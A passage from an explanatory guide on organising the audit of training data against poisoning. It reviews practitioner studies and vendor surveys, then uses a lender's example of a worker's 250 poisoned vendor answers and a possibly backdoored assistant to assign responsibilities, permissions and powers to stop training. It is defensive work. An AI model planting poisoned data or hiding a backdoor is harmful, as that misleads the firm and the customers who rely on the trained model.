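Interviews and surveys suggest that many firms have the same gap that would let worker 17's answers through. Most of this research is about the security of machine learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about who checks training data.

### What practitioners told researchers

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, an early study from Microsoft, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some organisations one person did both jobs. Ten organisations picked poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than picked any other. Yet 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer did not have the right tools to secure their models, and only six of the 28 were ready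 to assign staff to the problem. The paper's introduction puts the number without tools at 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that gave no usable answer. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks because large companies had released them. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, so the average firm was probably less prepared.

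*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of an online questionnaire run in 2020. The researchers analysed 83 of the 94 completed questionnaires after excluding students, though one later paper wrongly describes the study as 72 interviews. About two-thirds of respondents considered it important to secure their models, but 24% had never heard of any of four common attacks, including poisoning. When asked who took care of model security at work, most named themselves, a group or an expert. Some answered "nobody", and they worked in firms of all sizes. The researchers found no significant link between a firm's size and who was responsible, but with 83 people spread over nine size bands, they could have detected only a large one.

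One reason the work falls between teams is that few people know both machine learning and security. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that 82% reported knowledge of machine learning and 34.5% knowledge of security, but only 30.2% reported both. Two respondents described poisoning they had come across at work. One said that a partner firm's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Among respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to them, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach their data, but this does not rule out sabotage by labellers who already have access.

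For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. Usually nobody had defined who was responsible. Some took it on themselves, for instance by removing private information without being asked, while others thought it was a job for the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. A data scientist at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team but expected it to stop any attack first. But ordinary security does not stop a customer who extracts data by querying the model. The researchers recruited through a freelancing site, and freelancers may know less than permanent staff about what a security team does.

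The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It surveyed 12 professionals and, in a separate exercise on poisoning a chatbot, 15 students. Among the professionals, a background in security was significantly associated with more concern about attacks on models (p = 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures), while a background in machine learning was not (p = 0.056 and 0.101). The difference between those results is slight, and neither security result would remain significant after correcting for the six tests the researchers ran. They recruited some of the professionals through a conference in 2023, so some answers may date from then. This evidence is too weak to decide who should be responsible for the audit.

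One of the 15 participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that the processes for acquiring and cleaning data do very little to check for malicious intent. Research sometimes reflects the split between professions too. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) interviewed 16 people at nine organisations, including engineers, data architects and a quality lead, but nobody with a security job.

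### Surveys of who owns AI security

Companies that sell security products have run most of the surveys on who owns AI security, and they benefit if the results look alarming. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 73% reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. That conflict could be anything from a long discussion to two teams each refusing the job.

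Another vendor, Acuvity, asked in 2025 who led AI security. *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks* (Sutherland, 2025) reports that chief information officers came first with 29%, followed by chief data officers (17%), infrastructure teams (15%) and chief information security officers (14.5%), who usually lead other areas of security. The gap between second and fourth place could be due to chance, but no single role usually led AI security. The report, available from Proofpoint (2025), suggests that this division of leadership probably contributes to weak governance.

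Almost 60% of the 530 security professionals surveyed by the vendor Bedrock Security in 2025 had taken on new responsibilities for AI data within a year, according to CIO Influence's *Security Teams Taking on Expanded AI Data Responsibilities*.

The advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). Two-thirds of their organisations had a separate AI policy, but about 71% had never tested their AI systems against attacks, according to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). CISOs who were confident about managing AI risk over the next two years were more likely to report clear ownership of AI governance, according to Lagonsin's *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (2026). Among these optimists, 80% rated their leaders' understanding of AI risk as fair or good, compared with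 48% of the pessimists (Security Today, 2026). The survey recorded the CISOs' impressions rather than how many faults their teams had caught, and optimists may simply see everything in their firm as clearer.

### Four arrangements

A firm could assign the audit to its data scientists, its security staff, or a joint team, or it could put a separate reviewer over both groups. The lender can test each arrangement against three faults. Worker 17 has planted 250 poisoned answers in the vendor's delivery, one team's past decisions have skewed the refund labels against customers who write English as a second language, and a support transcript contains the working password of an internal database.

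The best argument for giving data scientists the job is that most useful checks depend on knowing the records. They know how often a normal answer recommends a loan, they can train a trial model, and they can correct what they find without asking another department. But they are judged on whether the model works and arrives on time. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees said short projects left neither time nor energy for security, and another said a bank would not give up accuracy for it. Data scientists who found worker 17's answers might delete them as bad data, which would destroy evidence and leave the worker's other deliveries unexamined.

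IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that the CISO should own AI governance because security leaders combine technical depth, risk management experience and a view across departments. IANS serves CISOs, but part of the argument is sound. Security staff know about attackers and access logs, and they seldom depend on the model's launch date. They are weaker at judging the records themselves. They would find the password within a day, but worker 17's file would pass their scans, and they might not consider unfair refunds a security matter. Giving security staff ownership can also make everyone else less careful. Mink and colleagues cite earlier software research in which developers who relied on designated experts stopped treating security as their own job.

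A joint team has people who can find poisoning, bias and security flaws. Mink and colleagues recommend security "champions", enthusiasts within the machine-learning team who encourage colleagues and keep in touch with security staff. Because champions may lack the expertise to build defences, they also recommend a specialist role for firms that can afford one. The usual objection to joint teams is that when two departments share a decision, each can believe the other made it. An embedded specialist whose pay and promotion depend on the head of data science may also hesitate to delay that person's project.

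Microsoft's experience with ordinary software gives some support for having security staff and data scientists work together. In early 2002, the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work led to a standard process for secure development. According to Kumar and colleagues, reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of the company's database software. These figures come from Microsoft's own staff, and much else changed between versions.

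A separate reviewer can best judge whether security staff and data scientists did their work, because the reviewer has no dataset of their own to defend. But the reviewer knows the data least and mostly sees what the others chose to write down. The review also comes last, so staff should deal with urgent problems, such as a password in a transcript, without waiting for it.

| Arrangement | Poisoned vendor batch | Skewed refund labels | Leaked password |
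|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists own the audit | Likely to notice the odd worker, less likely to investigate | Likely to find the gap, but may treat the labels as correct | May delete the record and leave the password working |
| Security owns it | Investigates well once someone finds a record, but may never find one | Likely to miss it | Finds it and has it changed |
| Joint team | Can find and investigate it | Can find it, if somebody has the task | Finds it and has it changed |
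| Separate reviewer over both | Notices if nobody compared the workers | Notices if nobody compared the groups | Too late |

The entries are based on reasoning rather than measurements. None of the studies and surveys above compared how many faults firms caught under different arrangements, so firms have to choose without that evidence. Researchers could provide it by giving copies of one dataset, with the same planted faults, to teams organised in different ways. They would need many teams for each arrangement, because one unusually good reviewer could decide a team's result.

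### Three principles

Whoever carries out a check should be able to recognise the fault it looks for, so the lender assigns its reviewers to the defects they know. No single profession should therefore carry out the whole audit.

Responsibility for the data should also go to whoever controls the pipeline, meaning the storage, scripts and software that turn raw records into a trained model. A security chief who answers for the data but cannot remove a record from it will be blamed for faults they could not prevent. People who can repair the data can also damage it or hide a mistake, so they should not control the log of their own changes.

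The third principle is that nobody should approve their own work, however honest they are. A data scientist who chose a vendor because it seemed reliable will still assume so when checking its records, and will repeat their original mistakes.

The principles conflict because the person who knows a dataset best is usually the one who built it. The lender can resolve this by dividing responsibility for the audit into three jobs. The builders search the data, someone else measures how well they searched, and a third person decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

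### Who does what for the 50,000 records

The consultancy Deloitte, which surveyed 662 senior technology leaders for a 2026 study, recommends that each important use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one person ultimately accountable for the outcome. Under this arrangement, security chiefs help define the controls but do not own the business result by default. Deloitte sells advice on such matters, but its recommendation fits the three principles.

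At the lender, the business owner is the head of lending, whose department will use the assistant. The reviewer is an experienced modeller from the credit-scoring team who had no part in building the dataset and reports to the chief risk officer. The table lists one accountable person for each task, even where several people do the work.

| Task | Who does it | Who is accountable | Who is consulted | Evidence left |
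|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and pass marks | Data scientists and a security engineer | Head of lending | Reviewer, legal staff, loan officers | Plan with a date earlier than the first check |
| Intake | Purchasing staff and a security engineer | Security chief | Legal staff on the contract, data scientists | Contract, delivery hash, quarantine log |
| Provenance | Data engineer | Head of data science | Vendor's project manager, legal staff on licences | Provenance record, signed log of changes |
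| Scans of files and contents | Security engineer | Security chief | Owners of leaked passwords, legal staff on personal data | Scan results, date each password was changed |
| Poison search | Data scientists, with loan officers reading flagged answers | Head of data science | Security engineer on likely attacks | Flags, verdicts, share of planted records found |
| Model tests | A data scientist who did not assemble the data | Head of data science | Security engineer on triggers, loan officers | Questions, answers, settings, control model |
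| Bias | Data scientists and new readers of old refund requests | Head of lending | Legal staff, affected customers | Chosen measure, group results before and after cleaning |
| Sign-off | Reviewer reports whether the data met the pass marks | Head of lending | Security chief, head of data science, legal staff | Signed decision containing the dataset's hash |
| Incident response | Security staff | Security chief | Legal staff, data scientists, vendor | Untouched copies, list of who handled them, timeline |

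The search for poisoned data is the task that both departments could most plausibly claim, but it belongs with data science because it consists mainly of training models and judging unusual records. Security staff write the planted test records and keep the list of them, so the people searching do not measure their own success. The reviewer can also reread a random sample of 300 flagged records that the data scientists dismissed as harmless. If all 300 dismissals were right, the share of wrong ones is probably below 1%, so 2,700 dismissals could still include up to 27 mistakes.

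Data scientists and security staff need a rule for handing over suspicious records. If a data scientist cannot explain one by the end of the working day, security staff take over finding out who wrote it. The data scientist saves a copy and does not contact the vendor. Security staff will receive some records that are only badly written, but that does less harm than warning the attacker.

Legal staff are easy to leave out. Only 11% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey considered legal, compliance and risk departments critical to their objectives. At the lender, legal staff decide whether the firm may train on the transcripts, what the vendor must disclose under its contract, and whether the firm must report an incident. They need to see the contract before anyone signs it, because worker numbers are hard to get afterwards.

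The head of lending is accountable for bias because only the lending department can change how the firm decides refunds. But its own staff made the skewed decisions, so people from outside the refund teams judge the old requests again, and the reviewer compares their decisions with the original ones.

The estimates for each check before training add up to about six working days for security staff and about eleven for data scientists and loan officers, mostly to read what the software flags. The model tests and the reviewer's work take additional time. If a plan names the right people but gives them no days for this work, it will not get done, as Mink and colleagues heard about other work left out of the schedule.

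### Separating the permissions

Separation of duties requires at least two people for any action that could do serious harm. This prevents a data scientist with a valid key from changing 60 answers, signing the change and starting the training run alone, which a table in a document does not. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to the preference data and reward functions that shape a model's behaviour.

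The lender can enforce this division of responsibility in its software. Data scientists can edit a working copy of the dataset, which the reviewer can read but not change. The training job accepts only a file whose hash both the reviewer and the head of lending have signed. Changing a fee unnoticed would then take two dishonest people or, more likely, one dishonest person and a careless signatory. The software should show the signatories what has changed since the last approved version, because they are unlikely to reread 50,000 records to find 60 altered ones.

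Security staff have no permission to edit records, but they hold the log, which data scientists cannot edit. OWASP also suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as edits outside office hours. Storage system administrators remain a weak point because they can often override every other permission. The lender can limit their number and alert the chief risk officer whenever one of them opens the training data.

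This slows down ordinary work. If correcting one spelling mistake needs two signatures, people will look for a way around the rule, so the lender should collect small corrections and approve them together once a week.

### Settling disagreements

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to settle because someone can check. The marketing department can say whether a branch's fee promotion was real, and the data scientists can retrain the model without the suspect records to see what changes.

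Security staff and data scientists sometimes disagree because they have different goals. For example, a filter for poisoned records flags 120 refund requests from second-language writers. The security engineer wants to delete them all, while the person measuring bias wants to keep them. Both have a point, because the requests may be poisoned, but deleting them would remove 12% of the group's records. A loan officer and a security engineer can read all 120 together in about two hours and delete only those that neither can explain. The decision would be different if worker 17 had written them, because who wrote a record is evidence that they can't get from reading it.

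The head of lending decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable and whether a small remaining chance of poisoning is worth a launch this month, because experiments cannot settle these questions. Those decisions must stay within the pass marks that the firm fixed beforehand. If the reviewer reports that the data missed a pass mark, the head of lending cannot sign off. The chief executive can grant a written exception with a reason and an end date, but not for a working password, a malicious file or an uninvestigated attack.

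Any dispute that lasts more than two working days goes to the chief risk officer, and the disputed records stay out of training until it is resolved. This default favours caution, but people could abuse it to delay a project they dislike. The two-day limit and a written reason for each objection help limit such delays.

### Stopping a training run

Stopping a run is usually cheap and reversible, so many people should be allowed to do it. The lender's fine-tuning takes hours. Suppose a needless stop wastes $2,000 of staff time, while a backdoored assistant would cost $500,000 to withdraw, investigate and replace. If stopping would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 2,000/500,000, or 0.4%. Even the filter whose flags are right only 8% of the time exceeds that threshold, so an unexplained flag found during training is reason enough to stop.

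The engineer running the job, the security engineer on duty and the reviewer can each stop it alone, without asking the head of data science. Each also needs the technical means to do so. A security engineer who must phone a data scientist to end the job can only ask for it to be stopped, so the lender should give security staff a control that cuts off the job's access to the data. Loan officers and contractors should have a number to call if they suspect a problem, and nobody should be penalized for a false alarm made in good faith.

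The head of data science and the security chief must both agree to a restart after reading a short note on what happened. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the chief risk officer, like any other dispute.

Deloitte recommends deciding in advance which events automatically trigger a pause. For the lender, these could be a mismatched hash, a confirmed poisoned record from any source in the run, or notice of a break-in at the vendor. A leaked password need not trigger a pause if its owner changes it at once, because the old password would no longer work even if the model memorised it. The auditors would still remove it from the data before the next run.

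A developer training a large model for months has to weigh a pause differently, because idle machines are expensive. It can save the model's current state, pause, and resume from there if the alarm was false, losing only the waiting time. The decision still depends on how the cost of pausing compares with the cost of continuing on compromised data, so the people who can stop training should know roughly what a day's pause costs before they have to decide.

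Deloitte also advises firms to rehearse their response to security incidents. Once or twice a year, the lender's security chief could report a fictional break-in at the vendor during a training run and time how long it takes someone to stop the run. If the engineer on duty has to ask who is allowed to stop it, the lender has found a problem that scanning the data would not reveal.

### A ten-person firm

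A firm with ten employees has no chief risk officer and may have only one person who can train a model. One interviewee in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that a proper defence would need three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. In some of the organisations Kumar and colleagues sampled, the same person was responsible for both development and security, and would have had nobody else to approve their work.

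A small firm can keep these duties separate with three people. A builder assembles the data, runs the scans and searches for poison. A checker, who has not edited the records, plants test records, recomputes the hashes and rereads a sample of the dismissed flags. A decider, usually the founder, signs off on the data or refuses to. The checker does not need to understand machine learning. Someone from customer support can write 50 subtly wrong answers in a day as test records and count how many the builder finds. That person is also likely to be the best judge of bias in replies to customers.

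The founder is a poor judge of risk when the firm needs the sale. The firm can email the pass marks to an outside adviser or a client before the audit starts, so that nobody can quietly relax them later. It can also pay an experienced outsider for two days to review the evidence, though in the EU the firm's own staff may have to handle any sensitive personal data used for bias checks.

The checks would take one person seventeen working days, which is most of a month. The firm can save time by using less data. If it leaves out the public dataset, it doesn't have to check a source whose authors are unknown, and if it buys 3,000 records instead of 12,000, it can read all of them in about a week. It can also skip the checks on activations and gradients, which take a lot of expertise and did poorly on realistic data. It should keep the comparison of vendor workers, the scan for passwords and the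 test with planted records, which take little time and catch serious faults. Somebody else must be able to stop the training job if the builder falls ill or leaves, so the checker should have the password for that control and have used the control once.

### Questions for vendors

Firms often assume that a supplier has taken care of security. Kumar and colleagues found organisations that expected their machine-learning provider to supply robust algorithms, and several of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents relied on cloud services without questioning them. In Deloitte's survey, 63% of leaders said they relied on vendors more than they had a year earlier. A participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* explained that a firm cannot assure its clients that its AI is secure if it has no assurance about its vendors.

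The lender's contract already asks for hashes, worker numbers and prompt notice of incidents. Before signing, it should also find out how the vendor divides responsibility among its own people:

- Can the same worker write a record and approve it? If so, worker 17 needed no accomplice.
- Who can edit a record after approval, and who reads the log of those edits? The answer should name different people.
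- How does the vendor pay its workers, and what happens to them when the project ends? Pay per record rewards copying, and the saboteurs in Grosse and colleagues' survey feared that the model would replace them.
- Do workers use language models to write answers, and who checks those answers? One model's fault can appear in the work of all 40 people.
- Which subcontractors take part, and which named manager answers for them?
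- Who may halt a delivery, and has anybody ever done so?
- What did the person who signs the vendor's certificate actually check?

A vendor may refuse to answer some of these questions, or answer them all well and still employ worker 17. The lender can read more vendor records after a vague answer and slightly fewer after a good answer it has verified, for example by asking to see the edit log for ten records it chooses. Whatever the vendor signs, the training run can't start until the head of lending signs.
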